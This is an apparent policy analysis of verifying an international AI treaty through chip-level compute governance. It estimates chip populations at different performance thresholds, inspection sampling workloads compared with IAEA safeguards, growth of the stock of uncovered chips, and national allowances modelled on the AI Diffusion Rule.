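Finding new clusters requires tracking single chips after they are sold. In their commentary on the draft, Scher and colleagues ask countries to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of chips above one H100-equivalent and to detect clusters that private citizens build from loose chips. They considered formal registration of all such chips and sales but left it out. They expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once countries have cataloged their clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to report new clusters.

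It is unclear whether "above one H100-equivalent" describes the chip or the sale. RTX 5090 purchases of any size would escape monitoring if it describes the chip, but an order for three would need monitoring if it describes the sale, because their combined TPP of 20,112 exceeds that of one H100. The second reading suits a treaty that counts groups of chips, though a buyer's separate orders would still have to be added up.

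The provision is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Another article requires countries to track every newly produced AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster, which leaves no way for a new chip to reach a private buyer. The article on clusters requires 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips, with no exception for a single chip. Read literally, these rules would apply to a shop selling one gaming card, unless the annex excludes gaming cards from the definition of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this dependence on definitions in general terms. They write that an agreement has to monitor every combination of chips above its threshold, so it must specify which types of chip to track.

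They also find that tracking chips from the factory, unlike searching for hidden sites, does not stop working at any particular cluster size, so sales records can usefully support a low group limit. But one H100-equivalent is too high a threshold for recording sales. The A100 and the H20 both fall below it, and since the 2026 revision, 17 A100s or 14 H20s make a covered cluster. MIRI added memory to the definition of a cluster but did not update the guidance on sales to match. Drafters could close this gap by requiring sales records for any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 or at least 80 GB of memory, while reserving declaration and inspection for groups. Most buyers would then have to give only a name and an address.

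## How many chips a threshold captures, and what inspecting them takes

How much work it takes to record every sale of a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 depends on how many such chips exist and where they are. Chip companies rarely disclose how many they have sold, so Epoch AI estimates sales from company revenue, reported prices and analysts' figures. The count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips comes from these estimates.

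### Four thresholds and their populations

The 20.2 million are dedicated accelerators, mostly from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The figure probably reflects sales up to the end of 2025, the latest date in Epoch AI's ownership data at the time. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates have a 90 percent confidence interval spanning about a factor of two. The data start in 2022 for NVIDIA and later for the other companies, and Epoch does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

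The newest accelerators, with a TPP above about 15,000, are the easiest to count. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is nearly the same total. AMD's MI325X, Google's newest TPUs and the H800s sold in China also exceed 15,000, so there were probably between 7 and 10 million chips this powerful at the end of 2025.

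Those NVIDIA chips make up about a third of the 20.2 million and have a combined capacity of about 10 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so a threshold of 15,000 covers well over half of the total computing power.

A threshold of 4,800 adds the A100, Amazon's Trainium2, Huawei's Ascend 910C and several kinds of TPU, but leaves out the H20. Analysts estimate that NVIDIA shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, and its $4.6 billion of H20 sales in early 2025 implies some 400,000 more at the prices Epoch assumes. Without the H20s, 18.8 million chips remain. Google's TPU v5e and Amazon's first Trainium also fall below 4,800, but Google does not disclose how many TPUs it uses, so a reasonable range is 14 to 19 million chips.

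A test based on TPP alone, with a threshold of 1,600, covers nearly all of the 20.2 million chips. It also covers smaller data-center chips such as the L4 and L40, which Epoch's NVIDIA estimate leaves out, and V100s sold before Epoch's data begin. These might bring the total to between 20 and 25 million.

The number of chips captured by the lower thresholds is much harder to estimate because Epoch excludes gaming cards and NVIDIA does not report its gaming sales by model. The RTX 4090 and 5090 exceed 4,800, and the RTX 4070 exceeds 1,600 based on NVIDIA's published rates. To include most gaming GPUs, the threshold would have to be around 800, just below the RTX 3060's score. Graphics-card makers ship tens of millions of cards a year. If people bought 30 million a year and kept them for five years, 150 million would be in use. If only half of those reached 800, the threshold would cover 75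 million, but this estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

| Coverage threshold (TPP) | Accelerators covered, end of 2025 | Gaming cards covered | Reliability of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 7 to 10 million | None | Good: NVIDIA's own totals support most of it |
| 4,800 | 14 to 19 million | RTX 4090 and 5090; no count by model | Fair for accelerators |
| 1,600 | 20 to 25 million | Probably tens of millions | Fair for accelerators, poor for gaming cards |
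| 800 | Somewhat more than 20 to 25 million | Roughly 75 million or more | Order of magnitude only |

The stock has grown since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If individual chips improved at the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the number sold rose by about half each year, and the stock would be about 30 million chips at the end of 2026. Much of the growth is in the most powerful chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, averaging 2.5 H100-equivalents each. A threshold of 15,000 covered only the newest chips in 2025, but it will soon cover most accelerators in use.

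### Owners and addresses

Inspectors would quickly find the owners of most of the chips, since Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the other 4.5 million into 1.12 million owned by Chinese buyers and 3.36 million owned by smaller companies or by owners Epoch can't identify. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch.

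The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and Epoch AI counts those chips as the cloud companies'. A treaty that placed duties only on owners would need cloud companies to know what their customers were doing.

Fewer chips can be traced to an address than to an owner. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total, which leaves about 17 million without a public address. Its researchers looked only for large sites, so a treaty body with legal powers could locate far more. Customs records already show the broad distribution, and Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Smuggled chips add some uncertainty. So do chips in transit, because a maker may record a sale when it delivers to a server assembler,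 weeks or months before anyone switches the chip on.

The number of sites matters as much as the number of chips, because inspectors have to travel to the sites. Pilz and Heim (2023), whom Koopmanschap and Barten cite, estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts (MW) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Ten megawatts corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 0.1 MW to roughly 100. The estimates predate most of the AI building boom and include data centers with no AI chips.

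Epoch AI's capacity figure of 15 million H100-equivalents gives a more recent ceiling of 1,500 sites with 10,000 each. The true number was probably far lower, because the biggest sites hold many times 10,000. The largest one grew from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI.

A low group threshold can multiply the number of inspection visits while adding very little computing power to what the treaty covers. If 1 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents were in groups of 100, those groups would add another 1,500 sites. In groups of 16, the same 1 percent would add more than 9,000.

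### The detection floor

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, so someone also has to look for undeclared ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites stop being reliable for this below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size stands out in satellite images because it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Smaller facilities use the same kinds of cooling as ordinary commercial buildings. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller facilities, because millions of businesses draw about as much power as 100 H100s.

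The evidence for this floor comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below that level, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four cases are too few to set the floor precisely. Intelligence agencies may do better than published research, but deliberate concealment would raise the floor. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search, which roughly limits the size of the largest hidden cluster.

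The floor also rises as chips improve, because satellites detect power and cooling rather than computation. Epoch AI assumes that a facility draws about twice the rated power of its chips. At that ratio, 10 MW runs about 7,000 H100s or 5,000 B200s. The 5,000 B200s have the computing power of about 11,400 H100s, so a 10 MW site with B200s can do about 60 percent more training than one with H100s and is no easier to see.

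The detection floor is more than 600 times higher than a group threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. For groups of chips between those sizes, a treaty depends on honest declarations, sales records and informants.

### Sampling declared chips

Inspectors do not have to examine every declared chip. Suppose that a violator is using k of the N registered chips for a forbidden training run. A chip picked at random has a probability of 1 − k/N of not being one of them. The probability that n picks all miss is (1 − k/N)^n, which is close to e^(−nk/N) when k is a small part of N. If P is the desired probability of finding at least one misused chip, the number to sample is:

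n ≈ −ln(1 − P) × N/k

If a violator uses 2,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, inspectors have to sample about 3,000 of 2 million covered chips, or 30,000 of 20 million, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the violator's. The required sample is about 3 (−ln(0.05)) times the number of covered chips, divided by the number the violator uses.

The formula assumes that the register is complete, that operators cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose, and that examining a misused chip always reveals the misuse. If an examination reveals misuse only half the time, the sample has to double. Inspectors cannot select a chip that is missing from the register, so a larger sample does not help them find hidden sites.

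*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that low-level software on each chip record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. An inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The developer would then have to produce a training record that leads to those weights. With monthly checks, about 95 percent of the chips in a run would hold at least one useful hash.

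Shavit's sampling formula refines the one above by multiplying k by that 95 percent and by calculating k as the training limit divided by what one chip can compute during the run. A violator who trains for longer needs fewer chips, but inspectors then have more time to pick one, so the chance of escape barely changes. Hashes are evidence against a developer only once the run has passed the limit, so the guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the limit, unless inspectors set their own target at half the limit.

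In Shavit's main example, the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP. They would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 a year, the job takes 232 inspectors.

The next table applies the simple formula to the stock at the end of 2025, using figures near the middle of the ranges above. It assumes P = 95 percent, a year-long run at 30 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, and a violator who uses the fastest chips in each band (B200s in the top band).

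| TPP of the chips | Assumed number | Checks a year, cap of 10^27 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 or more | 8.5 million | 540 | 54,000 | 540,000 |
| 4,800 to 15,000 | 8 million | 210 | 21,000 | 210,000 |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5 million | 43 | 4,300 | 43,000 |

For a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the three bands together need about 80,000 checks. This is fewer than in Shavit's example, mainly because a violator with 30 percent utilization needs more chips than one who achieves the full peak rate. Splitting the run across bands would not help the violator, since inspectors could still expect to check about three of the violator's chips.

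The training cap affects the inspection workload far more than the coverage threshold. Lowering the threshold from 15,000 to 1,600 raises the number of checks by less than half, while lowering the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP multiplies it by ten. At 10^24, inspectors would have to examine about one accelerator in 27 every year. Scher and colleagues use that cap in their draft, but they rely instead on keeping chips in monitored facilities where inspectors at first have ongoing physical access.

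Shavit's logging system remains a proposal, and many older chips lack the security features it needs. Without such logging, inspectors can use a spot check to confirm that a chip is where its owner declared it, but not to learn what it has been computing. For that they would need other evidence, such as power measurements or a rerun of part of the declared work.

### The workload of nuclear inspectors

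The closest existing comparison is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the agency made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 and verified 25,000 seals. Its inspectors fully inventory most of some 700 facilities, which Baker estimates involves examining about 140,000 items a year. The agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021, and its regular safeguards budget is around 150 million euros a year.

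At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector, spot checks would need about 80 inspectors under a cap of 10^25 FLOP and about 800 under a cap of 10^24, nearly three times as many as the IAEA has. Money would probably not be the main obstacle in either case. The IAEA's safeguards budget is less than 0.2 percent of the $111 billion that NVIDIA earned from data-center computing products in the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year.

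Site visits could be a heavier burden. Visiting 1,500 large sites twice a year would take 3,000 visits, close to what the IAEA already manages. If a low group threshold brought in another 9,000 small sites, visiting each of them once a year would raise the total to 12,000.

Baker expects the direct costs of inspecting AI chips to be lower than the IAEA's costs, or at most ten times as high, even with 2.5 billion chips in the world. But Baker assumes that a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, which fits a high training cap. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, about 47 B200s would be enough for a violation, so the cost estimate does not apply.

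The IAEA's record also shows how much inspections depend on declarations. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But the IAEA repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities, and it learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence services. Random sampling of chips would probably also work well for declared chips and poorly for undeclared ones.

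### Costs beyond the visits

Baker assumes that inspecting one chip could interrupt work on 100. If each interruption lasted a day, 80,000 inspections would take up 8 million chip-days, or about 0.1 percent of the year's capacity. That is a smaller share of the year than the two days Baker assumes a nuclear facility loses. A training run could lose more than this average, however, because its chips work in step and one stopped server can hold up all the others.

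Confidentiality is likely to cause more resistance. A data center contains model weights worth stealing and the private data of its cloud customers, and an inspector with physical access could be a spy. Shavit would reduce the risk by letting developers submit hashed records and letting operators remove the parts that store data before sending the selected chips to a neutral site. Baker notes that states have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all of them disclose the locations of their nuclear power facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

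A register of chips is sensitive because it would reveal to thieves and military planners where a country's computing power is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification without restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralize power. Its recommended safeguards include limiting verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A treaty that covered groups of 16 chips would give up the first safeguard.

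A threshold low enough to cover gaming cards raises a privacy objection. Shavit leaves consumer GPUs out of his scheme, arguing that enforcing rules on them would mean policing people's use of their own computers, which "would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The sampling formula works as well for 75 million gaming cards as for 20 million accelerators, but most of the cards selected for inspection would be in private homes.

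Many covered chips are also not used for AI. Shavit knows of no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or simulating the climate, and so expects some chips to be exempt from logging at first. Exemptions would also spare teaching and small research projects the burden of compliance. But inspectors could then draw conclusions only about the chips they were allowed to monitor.

### Tiered duties

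A treaty could set different requirements for chips at different performance levels. It could require full monitoring, with inspectors and usage logs, for chips with a TPP of 15,000 or more, and only registration of the owner, address and serial number for chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 15,000. Full monitoring would apply to the 7 to 10 million chips that provide well over half of the world's AI computing power, and registration alone would apply to another 10 to 18 million.

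Nuclear safeguards already impose lighter duties on some sites. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, states declare their uranium mines and mills, and inspectors may visit at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors do not audit the material there, and the agency must not verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Full accounting applies at facilities that handle more sensitive material.

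Registration is useful even without regular visits. It gives inspectors a list to sample from, and it makes an unregistered chip a violation in itself, so nobody has to prove what the chip was computing. It would cost relatively little if makers and sellers registered each chip before delivery. Chips already in use would be harder to register, because their owners would have to report them.

The drawback is that a violator would prefer chips with lighter requirements. Google's TPU v6e, for example, falls just below the level for full monitoring. About 1,150 of them could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a year at 30 percent utilization. If nobody checked the registered chips, the registry would show who owned them, but the run would go undetected.

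Random checks would close much of this gap. For a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the 13 million chips in the two lower bands would need about 25,000 checks a year, which about 25 inspectors could do. The treaty could also extend full monitoring to any site above a certain total capacity, whatever chips it contained. A limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents would subject a cluster of 1,150 TPUs to full monitoring, while a university laboratory would still only have to register its chips. Gaming cards could stay outside the register if sellers reported bulk orders.

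The tiers reduce monitoring more when the training cap is higher. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, registration and a few hundred checks should be enough for the lower bands. With a cap of 10^24, about 115 TPU v6e chips could complete a forbidden training run in a year, so the lower tier would need nearly as much monitoring as the upper one.

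## How uncovered chips add up over the years

A treaty with tiers like these would still leave chips with a TPP below 1,600 outside the register. One such chip adds little computing power, but owners keep chips for years and makers sell more of them every year. The total computing power of uncovered chips may therefore be harmless when the treaty takes effect but dangerous ten years later.

### A model of the uncovered stock

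A simple model adds up what makers sold over the last few years:

uncovered stock = N × p, summed over the last L years

N is the number of uncovered chips that makers sell in a year, p is the performance of each chip in H100-equivalents, and L is the number of years a chip stays in service.

Suppose makers sell one million uncovered chips a year, each with a TPP just under 1,600, or 0.101 H100-equivalents. Each year's sales then add about 101,000 H100-equivalents. If every chip lasts five years, the stock grows for five years and then levels off at about 500,000 H100-equivalents, because new chips then only replace retired ones.

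If treaty members instead raise the threshold by 30 percent a year to keep up with better hardware, and makers keep designing chips just under it, the threshold reaches a TPP of about 22,000 after ten increases. A chip just below that matches 1.4 H100s. The chips sold in years six to ten add up to about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly nine times the stock under the fixed threshold. This stock keeps growing by 30 percent a year for as long as the threshold does.

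For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. A year-long run to 10^27 FLOP needs 107,000 H100-equivalents, which is 21 percent of the uncovered stock under the fixed threshold and 2.4 percent under the rising one.

The model starts with no uncovered chips when the treaty begins, which is too optimistic. It also treats every uncovered chip as sitting just below the threshold, which is too pessimistic, although NVIDIA's L2 has a TPP of 1,544 and interwar navies built cruisers right up to their treaty limit. The next table shows the stock in year ten, in millions of H100-equivalents, for different sales and chip lifetimes.

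| Assumption changed | Threshold fixed at 1,600 | Threshold rising 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (one million chips a year, five-year life) | 0.51 | 4.4 |
| Three-year life | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Eight-year life | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 200,000 chips a year | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 10 million chips a year | 5.1 | 44 |
| Sales growing 15 percent a year from one million | 1.6 | 15 |

Sales are the weakest input, because the stock of uncovered chips grows in proportion to them and nobody knows how many chips makers would sell below a treaty's threshold. One million a year is probably too low if the treaty leaves gaming cards uncovered. Ten million cards a year with an average TPP of 1,000 would add up to 3.2 million H100-equivalents in five years, even if the threshold stayed fixed.

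### How fast a rising threshold would rise

The 30 percent in the illustration is a modest rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured a doubling time of 1.43 years, or growth of 62.3 percent a year, in peak 16-bit performance across 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. For the best chip of each year, the rate was 68.7 percent. Epoch AI's earlier studies, which they use for comparison, found 36 percent.

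The gap comes largely from the choice of chips. Epoch AI included 170 devices of many kinds and tracked ordinary arithmetic units separately from the matrix units that now do most AI work. Del Sozzo and colleagues included only NVIDIA's data-center chips and used whichever unit was faster. Their figure better reflects the chips that large developers buy, but Epoch AI's may be closer to the mixed hardware that a treaty leaves uncovered.

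NVIDIA's "Huang's law" implies that chip performance grows 138 percent a year, but it compares 16-bit performance in 2016 with 4-bit performance in 2024. Switching to shorter numbers normally doesn't raise a chip's TPP, so treaty members should ignore that figure.

If the threshold rose by 36 percent a year, the million-chip illustration would reach 6.5 million H100-equivalents in year ten. At 62.3 percent a year it would reach about 30 million, twice the world total that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026.

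A fixed threshold avoids this growth but covers more ordinary machines every year. A Copilot+ laptop must have a neural processor with a TPP of at least 320, a fifth of 1,600. If that minimum rose by 36 percent a year, it would reach 1,600 in just over five years, or in a little over three at 62.3 percent. Laptop chips may improve more slowly than data-center chips, but members would eventually have to exempt such machines or inspect them.

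The choice depends partly on the treaty's purpose. Aarne and Petrie argue that a treaty need only govern the moving frontier. This favors a rising threshold, since the uncovered stock may still shrink relative to what the leading developers own. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, far faster than 30 percent growth. But a smaller relative share would not help a treaty with an absolute cap on training, because a violator needs the same number of H100-equivalents to exceed the cap however many other people own.

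### How long chips stay in service

Evidence on the working life of AI chips is thin and contradictory. In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused technology companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of their chips over too many years (Fortune, 2025).

The shortest estimate comes from *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. It cites an unnamed Google architect who thought that GPUs at 60 to 70 percent utilization last one to two years, and three at most, because of thermal and electrical stress.

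A blog post by Goedecke collects evidence that chips last longer. Google has claimed to run eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, which NVIDIA began making in 2020. An anonymous commenter described a university cluster that lost fewer than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, which implies a failure rate below 4 percent a year.

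This evidence is not systematic, and companies have an interest in describing their hardware as durable. But if three years were the maximum, most of the early A100s would have failed by 2026, and Amazon's claim would be very hard to explain. Accounting practice also tends to assume longer lives. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) notes that Amazon lengthened its depreciation schedule for servers from three years to four in January 2020, and argues that GPUs stay useful for significantly longer than many critics claim. Five years is a reasonable middle value for a chip's lifetime, and eight is a cautious one.

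Data centers retire many chips before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data center with a limited power supply earns more per kilowatt from newer chips. Once an old chip's electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for, the chip is worth almost nothing.

Commercial replacement cycles understate how long uncovered chips could remain a concern for a treaty. A company that replaces its chips may sell them, and they still count towards the uncovered stock. A violator who cannot get newer chips has no reason to scrap old ones, and may accept electricity bills that would ruin a business. The "frontier lifespan" that Epoch AI measures, which runs from a chip's release to the last of the ten largest models that anyone trained on it, could also understate this period, because developers may stop using a chip for record-breaking models long before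 it stops working.

Real chips also fail at different ages. If sales are steady and the threshold is fixed, this does not change the stock's final level, which is yearly sales multiplied by the average time in service. Under a rising threshold, lifetime matters less, because the oldest chips are much slower than the newest. Lengthening the lifetime from three years to eight multiplies the stock by 2.7 under the fixed threshold but by only 1.6 under the rising one.

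### The falling need for computing power

While the uncovered stock grows, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a 2.8-fold fall per year, close to the threefold fall that Scher and Thiergart use, and the interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

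In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the measured gain to changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. They estimate that the remaining changes produced less than a 100-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. If they are right, the threefold figure overstates progress for anyone limited to a small stock of chips.

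The time until an uncovered stock is large enough for a dangerous run depends on both trends:

years = ln(need ÷ stock) ÷ ln(g × a)

If the stock of uncovered chips starts at 1 percent of the need and grows by a factor of g = 1.5 each year, while algorithmic progress cuts the need by a factor of a = 3 each year, the ratio of need to stock shrinks 4.5-fold a year and the stock meets the need in about three years. Without algorithmic progress, it takes about eleven years. The stock would grow 1.5-fold a year if the threshold rose by 30 percent a year and sales rose by 15 percent a year.

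The table gives the years until a stock that starts at 1 percent of the need catches up.

| Yearly fall in the need | Constant stock | Stock growing 1.3-fold a year | Stock growing 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 17.6 | 11.4 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 1.8-fold | 7.8 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 5.3-fold | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, even a constant stock becomes large enough in about four years, only one year later than a stock that grows 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, holding the stock constant gains almost six years. A limit on uncovered hardware would therefore gain much more time if combined with the restrictions on algorithmic research in MIRI's draft. However, those restrictions would be difficult to enforce, and nobody has measured how much they would slow progress.

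All these times assume that past trends continue, which becomes less certain further into the future. They are also based on the computing power needed to reach a given capability, not the treaty's cap. Better algorithms don't help a violator reach 10^25 FLOP sooner, but they make a run below the cap more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that members would have to keep lowering the threshold for computing power as algorithms improve, while better hardware and low-bandwidth training would make any given threshold harder to maintain.

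### Why nominal totals overstate the danger

Ten chips with a TPP of 1,582 each have about the same total TPP as one H100, but in practice they are less useful.

A violator using older chips would pay more for electricity and be easier to notice, because older chips use more power for the same computation. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance per watt of the best NVIDIA chips rose by 55.4 percent a year. At that rate, a chip five years behind the frontier needs about nine times as much energy for the same arithmetic. Half a million H100-equivalents with the efficiency of NVIDIA's V100 from 2017 would draw about 1.2 gigawatts at their rated power, before cooling. Modern chips would draw about a third of a gigawatt, based on the total of more than 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents given in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch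 AI finds*.

This disadvantage shrinks over time if the threshold stays fixed, because makers can use newer manufacturing processes for chips that stay below it. The stock would draw only 0.3 gigawatts if its chips were as efficient as NVIDIA's L4, although the L4 is itself covered under the American criteria.

Slower chips also tend to have less memory and weaker links, which the stock model does not capture. The model already removes failed chips at the end of their service life, so a further discount for failures would count them twice.

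Divided ownership reduces the threat from uncovered chips more than any other factor, because no single violator would control every uncovered chip in the world and most owners would be using theirs for something else. Suppose one violator had 1 percent of the half-million H100-equivalents, or about 5,000. At 30 percent utilization, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 21 years, too long to be a practical threat. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 11 weeks, or about two years if poor memory and links between chips cut utilization to 3 percent.

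A tenfold total discount would be plausible, but it would only delay the danger. If the gap between stock and need shrinks 4.5-fold a year, the delay is about a year and a half. If there is no algorithmic progress and the stock grows 1.5-fold a year, the delay is almost six years.

### Fixing the threshold

Holding the threshold constant is the simplest remedy and removes the largest source of growth in the model, but it does not limit sales of chips below the threshold. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per dollar rose by 40.8 percent a year across NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. If that continued, chips just under a fixed threshold would cost less than a fifth as much after five years, and buyers would probably want more of them.

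A fixed threshold also cannot compensate for better algorithms. If the compute needed to reach a given AI capability fell by a factor of three each year, members would have to cut the threshold from 1,600 TPP to 59 within three years to offset the fall through the threshold alone. A threshold of 59 is less than half the TPP of a mid-range gaming card from 2016.

### A national allowance

Members could instead limit the total TPP of uncovered chips in each country, much as the IAEA exempts small quantities of nuclear material only up to a national total. The limit would apply to the number of chips multiplied by their average TPP, so neither higher sales nor faster chips could raise the stock above it.

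The closest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the United States has since rescinded. It set country quotas for most of the world. The United States and 18 close partners had no quota, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. The table converts the quotas into H100-equivalents.

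| Who the quota applied to | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One country whose government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
| One buyer in one calendar year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |

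The country quota limited the chips in place at any one time. Chips stopped counting once they failed or were lost, damaged, resold or moved elsewhere, so a country at its limit could still replace old hardware. If chips last five years, a country could add about 10,000 H100-equivalents a year indefinitely. Under the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, officials would presume approval of license applications up to the quota and deny them beyond it.

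The company quotas are an example of a rising aggregate limit. They grew eightfold in two years because BIS wanted approved companies to stay about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need. BIS published the whole schedule in advance so that companies could plan, and left later years to an annual review.

A treaty could use the rule's unit and installed-base principle, but it would have to change most of the rest. The rule counted only chips at or above the thresholds in 3A090.a, so a country could import any number of weaker chips without using its quota. A treaty's allowance would have to count those weaker chips. Makers and importers could report yearly totals by country and model without naming private buyers. The treaty would also need a minimum TPP below which nobody has to count chips.

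The small-order exception would be dangerous to copy because BIS counted only licensed chips towards the country quota, and these orders needed no license. Ten buyers who each took the maximum for three years would have received 807 million TPP, more than the country quota. The rule relied largely on buyers to certify that they were within their limit, although exporters also had to report shipments. BIS also left out chips exported before 2025. A treaty that did the same would ignore the stock that exists when it takes effect.

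The size of the allowance matters as much as the counting. If a government could use all 49,900 H100-equivalents in one run at 30 percent utilization, it would need 2.1 years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only eight days to reach 10^25. For the smaller run to take a year, members would have to cut the allowance to about 1,070 H100-equivalents, which most countries probably exceed already with ordinary computers. The allowance could be about a hundred times larger if members were confident that no violator could gather more than 1 percent of it, but they would have to get that confidence from sales records and intelligence.

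Nobody knows how well such quotas work in practice. Exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. BIS could have refused licenses on its own authority, whereas a treaty would need an agreed response when a country reached its limit. One option is to treat any further chips as covered, so that people could still buy them but would have to register them.

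### Supervised retirement

An allowance tied to the installed base needs reliable evidence that old chips are gone. The Diffusion Rule stopped counting lost chips, but these may be the most worrying kind for a treaty. Members could keep every chip on a country's account until an inspector or an approved recycler confirms its destruction. If an owner exports a chip, it should move to the receiving country's account. A cautious rule would keep counting missing chips well beyond their usual service life.

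Retirement programs reduce the uncovered stock more when the threshold is fixed. Cutting the average chip's life from eight years to five lowers the final stock by 38 percent under a fixed threshold, but lowers the year-ten stock by only 17 percent if the threshold rises by 30 percent a year. With a rising threshold, most of the capacity is in recent chips, which owners will be least willing to give up.

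Natural retirement is also too slow to keep up with rapid algorithmic progress. If all sales of uncovered chips stopped and every chip lasted five years, 40 percent of a steady stock would still be in service after three years. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell to a third of its level each year, it would be down to 4 percent after the same three years. Members who wanted the stock to shrink that quickly would have to buy back working chips.

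Buybacks are practical for companies that replace thousands of chips at a time, because a recycler can collect them from one address and check the serial numbers. They are much less practical for gaming cards, which change hands privately and often end up in drawers. A country's allowance would probably need a permanent reserve for cards nobody expects to recover.

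## Defining chips by specification, by purpose or by use

A performance threshold cannot exempt gaming cards and still cover every data-center chip, because an RTX 5090 has a higher TPP than an A100. Drafters who want to treat the two differently could instead define covered hardware by the purpose a company designed or marketed it for, or by how its owner uses it.

| Definition | What an inspector examines | What a party could dispute | Usual error |
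|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Datasheets, chip designs, test results | Which precision, clock speed and circuits count | Covers fast chips that do no AI work and misses chips just below the line |
| Purpose | Design files, brochures, sales contracts, cooling and display outputs | Whose marketing counts, and what a "data center" is | Misses chips that makers sell for one purpose and buyers use for another |
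| Use | Usage logs, network links, power records, software | What a program was doing, and how much inspectors may see | Misses uses that owners hide or begin after a visit |

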